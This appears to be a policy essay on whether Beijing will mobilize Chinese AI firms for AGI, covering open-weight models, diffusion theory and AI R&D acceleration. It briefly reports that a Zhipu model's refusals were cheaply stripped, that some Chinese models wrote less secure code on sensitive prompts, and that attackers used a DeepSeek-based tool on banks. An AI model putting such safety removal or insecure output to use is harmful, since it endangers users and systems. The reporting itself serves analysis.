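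At first the companies only share ideas. By the end of the year they are sharing model weights and dividing tasks among their data centers, and their best researchers are merging into a collective led by DeepCent. The state builds a huge, closely guarded data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80 percent of new chips. The collective also uses almost half of the country's existing AI computing power. The rest runs services such as social media recommendations or is in clusters too small and scattered to be very useful.

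*AI 2027* gives a shortage of chips as China's main reason for centralizing. In the scenario's summary, China knows that it is falling behind, largely because it lacks computing power, and concentrates its chips so that one project can have about as many as a leading American laboratory. This makes sense given the arithmetic of pooling described earlier. But Asia Society found that by 2026 Chinese laboratories had reorganized around the shortage, which had become "a managed condition rather than a crisis." If so, China is under less pressure to centralize than the scenario assumes.

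Even in the story, nationalization alone doesn't let China catch up. The Chinese project has to combine different kinds of chips, many of them worse than American ones, and its algorithms keep falling behind because it has weaker models to help with the research. It catches up by stealing the leading American company's model in February 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore make a better case that Beijing could merge its laboratories than that merging them would be enough to catch up. They also have to assume, as Aschenbrenner did, that China's leader will change his mind.

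*AI 2027* did not present its story as a firm prediction. According to its notes, the forecasters' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, later than in the scenario, which showed something closer to the single most likely course. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that several of the forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved theirs earlier again in early 2026.

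In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague said that "China Wakes Up" had not yet happened. They said they were not China experts but "probably would have heard by now" if the party had merged the country's AI projects. They still thought 12 percent was a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power.

They also estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. The scenario came out in April 2025, and in it China "wakes up" about 15 months later. At 75 percent of the speed, that would take 20 months, until December 2026, if political events slow down along with the technology. The lack of nationalization was therefore not yet a clear failure of the forecast in August, but it will start to look like one in 2027 if it still hasn't happened.

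The sequel, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Beijing's existing powers over its companies seem better suited to that plan than to a race, since they are mostly powers to stop or slow things down.

### Signs of a real mobilization

Four changes would be good evidence that Beijing had begun to mobilize the sector for AGI.

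| Sign | What would count | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled computing power | Officials take chips from several companies and give them to one project | A national network and a larger draft plan, both for general use |
| Reassigned researchers | Leading staff of rival companies move to a joint laboratory | Travel limits, but no known transfers |
| An end to publication | The top developers stop releasing papers and model weights at about the same time | Open releases continue, despite proposals to limit exports of frontier models |
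| A named program | The leadership announces or funds an AGI project with its own budget | None known |

Computing power is the easiest sign of mobilization to misread. A large company losing computing power that it wanted to keep would point to mobilization, but building a computing network doesn't make anyone give up chips for AGI. *China's AI takes off* (2026), a brief from the National University of Singapore, lists one such network, the "China Computing Net", among the country's massive infrastructure projects and says that this infrastructure helps spread AI through the economy.

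A company that stops publishing its models may simply want to charge for them. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of hypothetical scenarios about a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, includes one in which the model stays inside laboratories and ministries and the public hears only rumors. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether such a model existed, but they would notice if DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu all stopped publishing within the same few months.

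A change in chip policy would also reveal Beijing's priorities. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, Beijing is still trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant. If it suddenly let its best laboratories buy every foreign chip they could get, that would probably mean it had decided speed mattered more than self-reliance.

### What mobilizing would cost

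If the companies merged, Beijing would lose some of the benefits of competition described earlier, including the variety of ideas and the pressure to cut costs. The merger would also interrupt their work, since they would have to agree on shared software and decide whose model to continue.

Beijing might lose foreign chips as well. Rhodium Group projects how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two American policies, counting what those companies rent abroad. If Washington lets them rent American chips through large US cloud companies, the American lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to 3 or 5 times by 2030, depending on China's own chip production. If Washington strictly enforces its controls, the lead reaches 12 times in 2027, and by 2030 it is 5 times if Chinese production grows quickly or 17 times if it grows slowly. With slow growth,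 strict enforcement would leave China with less than a third of the computing power, relative to America's, that it would have under the looser policy.

An open drive for AGI would make the stricter policy much more likely, which gives Beijing a reason to hold back. But that reason weakens as the controls tighten, because China has less access left to lose by mobilizing. A November 2026 US rule already closes the loophole that let Chinese developers rent US computing power in overseas data centers.

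The travel limits show how China might also lose talent in a mobilization. According to InternetUA's account of a Bloomberg report, the limits may force people with global ambitions to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. Those who stay may learn less from colleagues abroad. An analyst named Li, quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), says that "what stops moving is the tacit layer," meaning the practical knowledge that people pass on by working together and rarely write down.

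The party would also have to trust whoever ran the project. ChinaTalk's Skeptic recalls that in 2013 Premier Li Keqiang invited Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, to exclusive meetings and praised the company for creating jobs. The government later targeted Alibaba in its crackdown on technology companies. A DeepCent that controlled half the country's AI computing power and most of its best researchers would be far more powerful than Alibaba was then. Officials could put a ministry in charge instead, but they might lose the founders and engineers who had made the company worth taking over.

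These drawbacks make mobilization unattractive to a leadership that doesn't believe AGI is close and decisive, but they wouldn't stop one that did. Chinese policy can change. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, as the leadership's view of the country's technological and economic position has changed.

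### How much warning Washington would have

The warning time would depend on which stage of mobilization came first. An order to share research methods would involve few people and no construction, so the United States might have no warning. A project that needed a giant data center would take much longer.

The scenario allows a rough estimate of how long this would take. In the scenario, the Tianwan site has computing power equal to 2 million Nvidia H100 chips by February 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues count one Huawei 910C as about 0.4 of an H100, and Rhodium's estimates of Huawei's possible 2027 output, given earlier, range from 1.2 million to 6 million chips. If all of those chips performed like the 910C and 80 percent went to the site, filling it would take about one year at the higher rate (2 ÷ (6 × 0.4 × 0.8)) and about five years at the lower rate. Newer chips would shorten both times.

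Beijing could mobilize faster by taking chips that companies already have. But Alibaba and Tencent report their spending to shareholders every quarter, and their cloud customers would notice if the servers disappeared. Washington would probably learn of such a seizure within months, if not before it began.

Outsiders would notice a mobilization only if they were looking for it, however. CSET complains that the Wuhan project attracted no attention outside China, although CSET's researchers think it could matter far more than DeepSeek's early work. Reporters learned of the travel limits from people who knew about them, and such sources may become rarer as the rules tighten.

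Some analysts would say that mobilization has already begun, so there is no warning to wait for. The Jamestown Foundation cites the investment firm Shanda, which decided to recruit a Tsinghua professor for an AGI venture that would compete with DeepSeek, as a sign that private capital is "already moving to match Party priorities." But if mobilization means pooling resources, the same event is evidence of fragmentation, since China now has one more laboratory competing for chips and researchers. In October 2025, Jamestown predicted that Beijing would set more prescriptive targets for computing power and model capability in the short run. Whether it does could help settle the matter. If Beijing ordered companies to reach a given capability level by a given date, and gave them the chips to do it, that would be hard to explain as ordinary industrial policy.

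## Open-weight models: state influence or commercial choice?

If China's leading AI developers all stopped publishing their models, it would be a sign that Beijing had begun to mobilize them. Some members of Congress, however, see publication itself as a state campaign. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the report's fourth finding, the committees call open release "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence." The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted."

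The accusation bears on premise 2 of the race argument, that the Chinese state can coordinate the country's AI companies. Open release would be strong evidence for this premise if the state had persuaded a dozen rivals to give away their most expensive product for the good of the nation, but it is no evidence of coordination if each company had its own reasons.

### The case for a state campaign

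The two committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. After the House intelligence committee warned against that equipment in 2012, small American phone carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to trace, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

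Their evidence of intent comes mostly from Chinese officials and scholars. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence," and researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding." *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes a law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them.

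The State Council's phrase shows that the government wants Chinese AI to spread. It is weaker evidence of a plan to make foreigners dependent on it, because most governments want their companies' software to have international influence, and the White House wants the same for American AI. The academics write more openly about dependence, but they don't set policy.

Beijing does use the models for diplomacy. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body through which China promises to help developing countries with AI. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), cheap and capable models such as Kimi K3 underpin this diplomacy and China's bid to set the rules for AI.

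The chairmen also write that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses, and an annex to their report covers state support for these companies. This fits Zhipu better than DeepSeek, whose early funding was private. In *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, Peng (2026) relays reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion that October with backing from Tencent.

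Many of the subsidies don't require a company's models to be open. In *Two Loops*, the March 2026 USCC staff paper, Luong reports that three provinces offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half, and that the government helps pay for access to models through APIs. A company with a closed model could benefit from both. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested specifically in open-source AI, but Luong puts the sums in the millions, far less than Zhipu alone spends on research.

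### Luong's two feedback loops

The USCC paper takes its title from two feedback loops through which, in Luong's account, open release makes Chinese AI stronger.

The first loop is in software. A laboratory publishes a model's weights, and other developers adapt the model, often for a narrower job. Many publish their versions. Rival laboratories can build on these improvements without paying to train a new model from scratch, and their better models attract more users, who improve them further. ByteDance, for example, adapted a small Qwen model from Alibaba, one of its main competitors, to write captions for videos. In late 2025 the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

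China can't keep this loop to itself, because American developers can download the same models and learn from the same papers. The original developer also gains less from the loop than it may seem, because a company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends nothing back to Alibaba unless it chooses to publish its work.

The second loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer takes a small open model produced by the first loop and adapts it to a task such as spotting defects. Cameras and sensors record the work, and the manufacturer uses the recordings to train a better version, which can take on more tasks and produce more data. This doesn't require the most advanced chips, so Luong thinks American export controls do little to stop it.

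Luong's main example is an intelligent factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved a little over 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. Such savings are useful, but they would add up to a national advantage only if China had a great many such factories and some way of combining the lessons from them. Zhipu's Tang Jie wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data remained "fragmented and scattered."

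The second loop works without foreign users, so it gives Beijing a good reason to want open models at home but not to care whether foreign companies such as Airbnb use them. Luong is also much more cautious than the House committees, which call the strategy "deliberate." She calls it "an open question" whether China's approach reflects strategic preference or adaptation to necessity.

### How far the models have spread

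Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face in August 2025, according to figures Luong cites. By the end of that year, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees more recently put Chinese models' share of downloads from the leading site at 41 percent over the preceding year.

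Downloads are a rough measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same model hundreds of times and a company may serve millions of customers from a single download. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* repeats a Chinese newspaper's report that Chinese models accounted for more than half of global token use in February 2026. That count probably covers only part of the market, because outsiders can't see most of the tokens that closed services process. Luong repeats a venture capitalist's rough estimate, which isn't based on a survey, that 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models.

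The committees had better evidence on three American companies, which gave them documents and briefings. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

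DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Replacing one, which was part of a larger system, could take six months, but the company said it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. These are the most useful figures in the accounts of the report because they measure dependence rather than popularity, and they suggest that DoorDash does not depend heavily on most of the models. Carriers that had installed Huawei equipment on their towers could not have switched as easily.

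### Why a company would give its model away

Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, has explained why the company opened its flagship model after keeping it closed in 2024. DeepSeek's success with R1 in January 2025 showed Zhipu's leaders that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money from its API. "You need to expand the cake first," Li told ChinaTalk, in an interview that Cheung and Wang quote. He also said that Zhipu had to be open to enter the American market, where "people just don't accept your API." American companies that distrust Chinese servers can run an open model on their own servers.

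Fame also helps a start-up recruit engineers and raise money. Luong cites Moonshot and MiniMax as newcomers that quickly became well known through widely downloaded models.

A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers another reason to publish their models, because they can reach far more users that way than they could serve themselves. A company that offers its model only as a service needs chips for every customer, whereas people who download a model supply their own. Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power.

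Companies can still make money from free models. Alibaba can rent servers to people who want to run Qwen. Zhipu earns much of its income by installing models on customers' own hardware, and Wallstreetcn's *海外研究员眼中的中国AI* reports that its gross margin was 41 percent in 2025. Many of those customers are state-owned companies, so the state supports Zhipu as a buyer as well as an investor.

Li had a reason to call the choice commercial, since Zhipu was trying to win over suspicious Americans. But the explanation doesn't depend on his word, because giving away a product is a sensible way for a challenger to win users from a leader. Meta published the weights of its Llama models while the leading American laboratories kept theirs closed, and few people would attribute Meta's decision to the US government.

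The Chinese state gets some of the benefits of open weights even if no one abroad uses the models. Domestic chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights are public. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run it offline on secret data, without depending on a supplier who could cut them off. The House committees found one Chinese military project that called for models from four developers on a network with no internet connection.

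### Whether the state or the companies moved first

| Date | The state | The companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI plan promotes open-source platforms | Baidu and others start open projects, inspired by Meta and Google |
| 2021 | Five-Year Plan repeats the support for open development | |
| 2023 | | Open Chinese models come to outnumber closed ones |
| 2024 | | Zhipu keeps its flagship closed |
| January 2025 | | DeepSeek releases R1, and Zhipu changes course |
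| August 2025 | AI+ plan again endorses open development | |
| July 2026 | Officials discuss limiting foreign downloads | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 |
| October 2026 | Ministries propose export rules | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 becomes available for download |

The state endorsed open-source AI before any of today's companies had a large language model to publish, so it didn't simply adopt their idea after it had worked. But the endorsement was general and can't explain the timing of the companies' later decisions. Zhipu was still keeping its best model closed seven years after the 2017 plan. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that Baidu also pursued a closed strategy before it began releasing the weights of some flagship models. In Zhipu's case, at least, a competitor's success prompted the move to open weights, which the state's plans had not done.

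The AI+ plan came seven months after R1, when many Chinese companies were already publishing their model weights, so officials were encouraging a practice they could see working.

### Licenses, closed models and export rules

A state campaign and commercial decisions would often look alike, since both would produce good models at low prices. They should differ in which models stay closed and in what happens when releasing weights is no longer profitable.

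ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, although it has published smaller ones such as the video captioner. Doubao is already the most popular AI app in China, so ByteDance has little to gain by helping its rivals. Alibaba publishes most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Chinese media described an argument inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers put more weight on API revenue. One would expect a company to decide this way. A supporter of the House committees' view could fairly reply that a campaign doesn't need every model and that Beijing can leave the details to managers, but a campaign is loosely run if the owner of the country's most popular AI app can opt out.

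Some Chinese developers' new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which the chairmen take as a sign that "the monetization phase has begun." On their account, Beijing let the models spread cheaply and the developers are now charging for them. But start-ups everywhere give products away to gain users and charge later, and these have large losses to cover. If Beijing mainly wanted influence, it would presumably rather pay the developers to keep the models free. The licenses therefore fit the commercial explanation somewhat better, though they don't rule out state influence.

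The best test of state influence came in 2026, when Beijing began to worry about its best models leaving the country. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu that summer about limiting foreign downloads of their weights while still letting overseas customers use the models as a service. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes industry warnings that tighter controls would slow innovation and limit adoption abroad. So officials were considering restrictions while companies defended the spread of Chinese models, the reverse of what one would expect if the state had been pushing reluctant companies to publish.

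The chairmen see the same talks as evidence for their side, because a country that controls access can exploit it. That argument is strong for a hosted service, which the provider can switch off, but much weaker for weights people have already downloaded, which keep working whatever Beijing decides. Losing future versions would hurt users only if they had no good alternative.

On October 16, China's commerce ministry published its proposed export rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 technologies on the list are AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said in official answers that the rules would ban the export of AI-driven techniques for generating malicious code and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. A company would need a license to install a restricted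 model on a customer's machines abroad, but not to offer it through an API, an app or a website.

The ministry was lenient toward open release. Technology that is already public would fall outside the rules, and new open-source releases would get automatic licenses almost as soon as developers reported them. The ministry said it had listened to the main companies, and the draft was much milder than the limits on downloads it had discussed in the summer. It also gave a reason that supports the House committees. It promised extra help with technology exports among members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization, so influence abroad is evidently one of the things Beijing wants from open models.

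Under automatic licensing, officials would also learn what each developer was about to publish, and they could tighten the terms later. Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, has proposed that developers register basic models, submit frontier models to a security review and export controls, and in principle not publish the most sensitive ones. When Kimi K3 came out, Dean Ball, who criticized the USCC's Manhattan Project proposal and now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. One explanation, which an engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang, is that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and the United States, which does, already has better ones.

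On this evidence, commercial motives explain most of why Chinese companies began to publish model weights and which of them still do. The state's approval explains why they can continue. The two explanations should become easier to tell apart as Chinese companies get more chips. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that Chinese capital expenditure on AI will double in 2026, to 932 billion yuan. If companies publish mainly because they can't serve every user themselves, they should keep more of their best models closed as that spending turns into data centers. The committees' account will be much more plausible if companies instead keep publishing against their own interests and the state covers the cost.

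### Harms that don't depend on a plan

A foreign model can cause harm even if nobody intended it to. Chinese rules require chatbots to avoid certain political topics, and a model trained to follow those rules may also avoid the topics when people abroad use it. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees also cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. The flaws could be an unintended result of training, but attackers could exploit them as easily as deliberate ones.

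Privacy depends heavily on where a company runs the model. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on China, April 2025) announced a report that accused DeepSeek of secretly passing American users' data to the Chinese Communist Party. By November 2026, the committees accepted that running a model on American servers greatly reduces that risk. They now worry more about dependence and what the models can do.

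The chairmen's most serious evidence concerns hacking. An American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks without help. According to Bot Mutiny, cutting the model's refusals of harmful requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent cost an estimated $4,400. The chairmen also cite public reports that someone breached several South Korean banks with a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. These dangers exist because the models have these abilities and nobody can recall them. An American open model with the same abilities would be just as easy to misuse, so replacing Chinese models with American ones would not solve this problem.

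### An American open model and the race to AGI

The committees make 12 recommendations, starting with a national effort to build American open-weight models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, with narrow exceptions, and introduce an "AI bill of materials" so that buyers know which models a product contains. In the ranking they consulted, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley (2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*) that companies and utilities would always put a lower initial cost ahead of security.

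The case for an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models is strong whether or not Beijing planned their spread. Airbnb and DoorDash wanted cheap models they could adapt and run themselves, and American developers had not offered a good enough one. Without an alternative, restrictions would mainly raise costs, as Chinese experts said in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026). Global Times is a party newspaper and called the inquiry "politically driven," but the experts' point about costs is sound.

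None of this requires AGI. Airbnb would have a reason to switch from Qwen to a model that summarized support calls as well at a similar price. Luong describes the Chinese approach as a different theory of how a country comes to lead in AI, "not through a single breakthrough model" but through wide adoption and constant improvement. A crash program to build a breakthrough model would be poorly matched to that kind of competition.

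The chairmen write that America is racing to build "Super Intelligence" while Beijing uses "stolen intelligence to close the gap." In that description, only the United States is racing, and China is following. The chairmen come closest to supporting a race when they warn that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. That warning is a good reason to repair vulnerable software quickly, but it also casts more doubt on whether an American lead would last.

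## Does leading at the frontier decide the contest?

Even if American companies kept their lead in AI models, the United States might not gain the decisive advantage described in premise 4 of the race argument. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that pulled ahead in past industrial revolutions were the ones that used new technology most widely, whether or not they had invented it.

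### Two theories of how technology makes countries powerful

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which influential historians such as Paul Kennedy popularized, according to a review of the book published by the IMF (2024). In this theory, a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries before anyone else and earning something like monopoly profits from them. A government that accepts this theory will spend heavily on breakthroughs and try to stop them from leaking abroad, as a Manhattan Project for AGI would.

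Ding's alternative starts from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most sectors and work well with other inventions. They can raise productivity across an economy, but only after businesses in many industries learn to use them, which may take decades. The country where this happens fastest gains the most.

Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, summarizes these cases. Britain led the first because mechanization spread through many trades. In the second, Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts and using basic chemical processes in many industries. In the third, Japanese companies dominated consumer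 electronics and other new industries in the 1980s, yet computers spread more widely through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

Japan is the most useful case because leading-sector theory predicted that it would overtake the United States. David Kang, one of the reviewers, objects that Japan had too few people to do so and that its politicians avoided needed reforms. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's, with output per person at about 85 percent. This shows that Japan was a serious rival, but it doesn't show that slow adoption of computers held it back.

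Ding thinks differences in skills explain why some countries adopt faster. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can fit a technology to a particular business, and schools to train them. British mechanics' institutes trained them through evening lectures, and American universities later did so through computer science degrees. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, another review, attributes America's success against Japan to its broad base of software engineers. In his reply, Ding suggests, only as an idea for future research, that decentralized systems may be better at training such people because they can respond to changing demand. If he is right, a centrally mobilized China would be a weaker competitor in adoption than a fragmented one.

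### China's diffusion deficit

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) distinguishes innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce breakthroughs new to the world, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the economy. Ding (2024) complains in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that debates about China's rise overwhelmingly concern innovation. In February 2023, 21 months before the USCC recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, Ding (2023) told the commission that China is far from being a scientific and technological superpower when judged by diffusion capacity.

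AI was too new in 2023 for Ding to measure its spread directly, so he looked at similar, older technologies. The South China Morning Post's *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears* quotes his testimony to senators that China's adoption rates for cloud computing and industrial software "lag far behind the US." The reasoning is that a company with records on paper, or on one old computer, will have trouble applying AI to them. Ding's *China's AI Implementation Gap* also cites regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills.

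These measures are indirect and several years old. The gap in cloud computing seems to have lasted, since an estimate Kendra Schaefer cited in 2026 put China's cloud utilization rate at less than half of America's. But a country can adopt a technology without first adopting the one that usually precedes it. Many Chinese consumers went from cash to phone payments without using credit cards in between, and a factory can install an AI camera to spot defects without first buying a full set of industrial software.

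### Capability multiplied by use

A simple formula shows why diffusion could matter more than a lead in models:

benefit = capability × share of the economy using it

Suppose a country's benefit from AI equals the AI's capability multiplied by the share of the economy that uses it. One country, the leader, has a capability of 1.5 and 10 percent adoption, so its benefit is 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. Another, the adopter, has a capability of 1.0 and 30 percent adoption, so its benefit is 1.0 × 0.30 = 0.30, twice the leader's.

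The leader could catch up by doubling its capability to 3.0 or its use to 20 percent. A frontier race or a megaproject aims only to raise capability, and it might reduce use. A program that kept its best models at a secret site would keep them from American businesses as well as from China. The USCC's proposed priority rating would also put government orders for chips ahead of those from companies that serve AI to customers. If use fell to 5 percent, the leader would need a capability of 6.0 to catch up. Training people to use AI, or changing the rules that keep it out of hospitals, could bring the same benefit for much less money.

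The formula is a simplification. Capability has no natural unit, so "1.5 times as capable" is only an illustration. Capability and use also affect each other, because people find more uses for a better model and need less help installing it. Some jobs also require a minimum level of capability. A model that can't do reliable drug research is useless for that purpose, however many laboratories install it.

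### Replacing one race with another

Some analysts have concluded that the United States is running the wrong race, so Ding's theory may not be a reason for Americans to worry less about China. China's AI+ plan is a diffusion program, with targets of 70 percent penetration for AI agents, applications and devices by 2027 and 90 percent a few years later. Rhodium Group calls these targets vague and hard to quantify but takes the ambition behind them seriously. It criticizes Washington's belief that the United States can "lock in" its advantage through chips, cloud computing and frontier models, and it wants America and its allies to pool their markets to match China's scale. Brookings asks whether the United States is "even running the right race." Even Ding writes of an "AI diffusion race" in his reply to reviewers, although he thinks the United States is well positioned to win it.

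A race to diffuse AI fits Chinese policy documents far better than a race to AGI does. It also has no end point, and one side's gains need not hurt the other. A hospital in Ohio that uses AI to read scans benefits whether or not a hospital in Wuhan did so first. Companies that compete for the same customers do have a reason to hurry, but being a year late would lose them sales without threatening their country's independence. So it would be a mistake to apply the urgency of the AGI argument to diffusion without adjusting it.

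The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly show which country is ahead. Brookings gives many Chinese examples, including robotaxi services expanding to cities around the world, delivery drones in Shenzhen and Shanghai, and a phone from ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant can operate apps by itself. Apple had not yet released a phone with comparable abilities. Chan told Congress that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But he also said that America's Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving cars, and that American companies earn far more from their models.

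None of these figures measures the share of Chinese or American businesses that use AI, which is the measure Ding's theory requires. Many of the examples can come from a few rich cities, and a country that makes robots may not yet be using them productively. Revenue is a better guide in one respect, because customers keep paying only for what they find useful, but it undercounts the use of free and cheap models. The evidence is consistent with China leading in phones and machines and the United States leading in paid business software, but it is too thin to establish either lead.

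Official figures may not show whether adoption has succeeded. Victor Seow, a historian at Harvard and another of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, asks what counts as successful adoption "and according to whose metrics." A local official who has to meet a 90 percent adoption target has an incentive to count a chatbot that nobody uses.

Downloads of Chinese open-weight models are an even worse measure of China's own adoption, so they don't show that China has overcome its diffusion deficit. In Ding's theory, a country gains from using a technology, not from making it. When Airbnb runs its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen, most of the productivity gain goes to the United States. Rhodium reports that American companies increasingly use expensive frontier models for their hardest work and cheap open-weight models for routine tasks. If many of the cheap ones are Chinese, China is helping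 the United States adopt AI.

### What happens if AI improves itself

The main objection to this argument is recursive self-improvement. Unlike electricity, AI could do research that improves the technology itself. If that research makes the leader's capability grow fast enough, wider use of AI elsewhere can't make up the difference.

In the table, the leader's capability doubles every year, while use stays at 10 percent for the leader and 30 percent for the adopter. In one case the adopter never improves its models, and in the other it stays seven months behind the leader. At that rate of doubling, a seven-month lead makes the leader's models about 1.5 times as capable as the adopter's, the same gap as at the start.

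| Year | Leader's capability | Leader's benefit | Adopter's benefit, models never improve | Adopter's benefit, seven months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 2.40 |

If the adopter stands still, the leader catches up after one year and is far ahead after three. But if the adopter stays seven months behind, it gets twice the leader's benefit every year, however good the models become. For a decisive lead, progress must therefore be not just rapid but accelerating, so that a seven-month lag means a larger gap in capability than before. If capability doubled every six months, the leader's models would be about 2.2 times as good as the adopter's, which wouldn't offset the adopter's threefold advantage in use. If it doubled every three months, they would be about five times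 as good, and the leader would win. The two would break even at a doubling time of just under four and a half months.

The best public evidence that progress is speeding up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined test score, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

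The estimate is uncertain. Other analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the result to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons for that lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the most important judgment.

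Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, thinks the finding implies an enormous change inside the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backward from the doubling:

1. Overall progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If only the methods are speeding up, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
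2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power is fixed, labor must rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the increase in labor needed today may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times. Cotra worries that researchers who work this fast will build better AI, which will speed them up again. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly suggests that AI systems might be building their successors without human help in less than a year. Both writers present this as an extrapolation, not a settled forecast.

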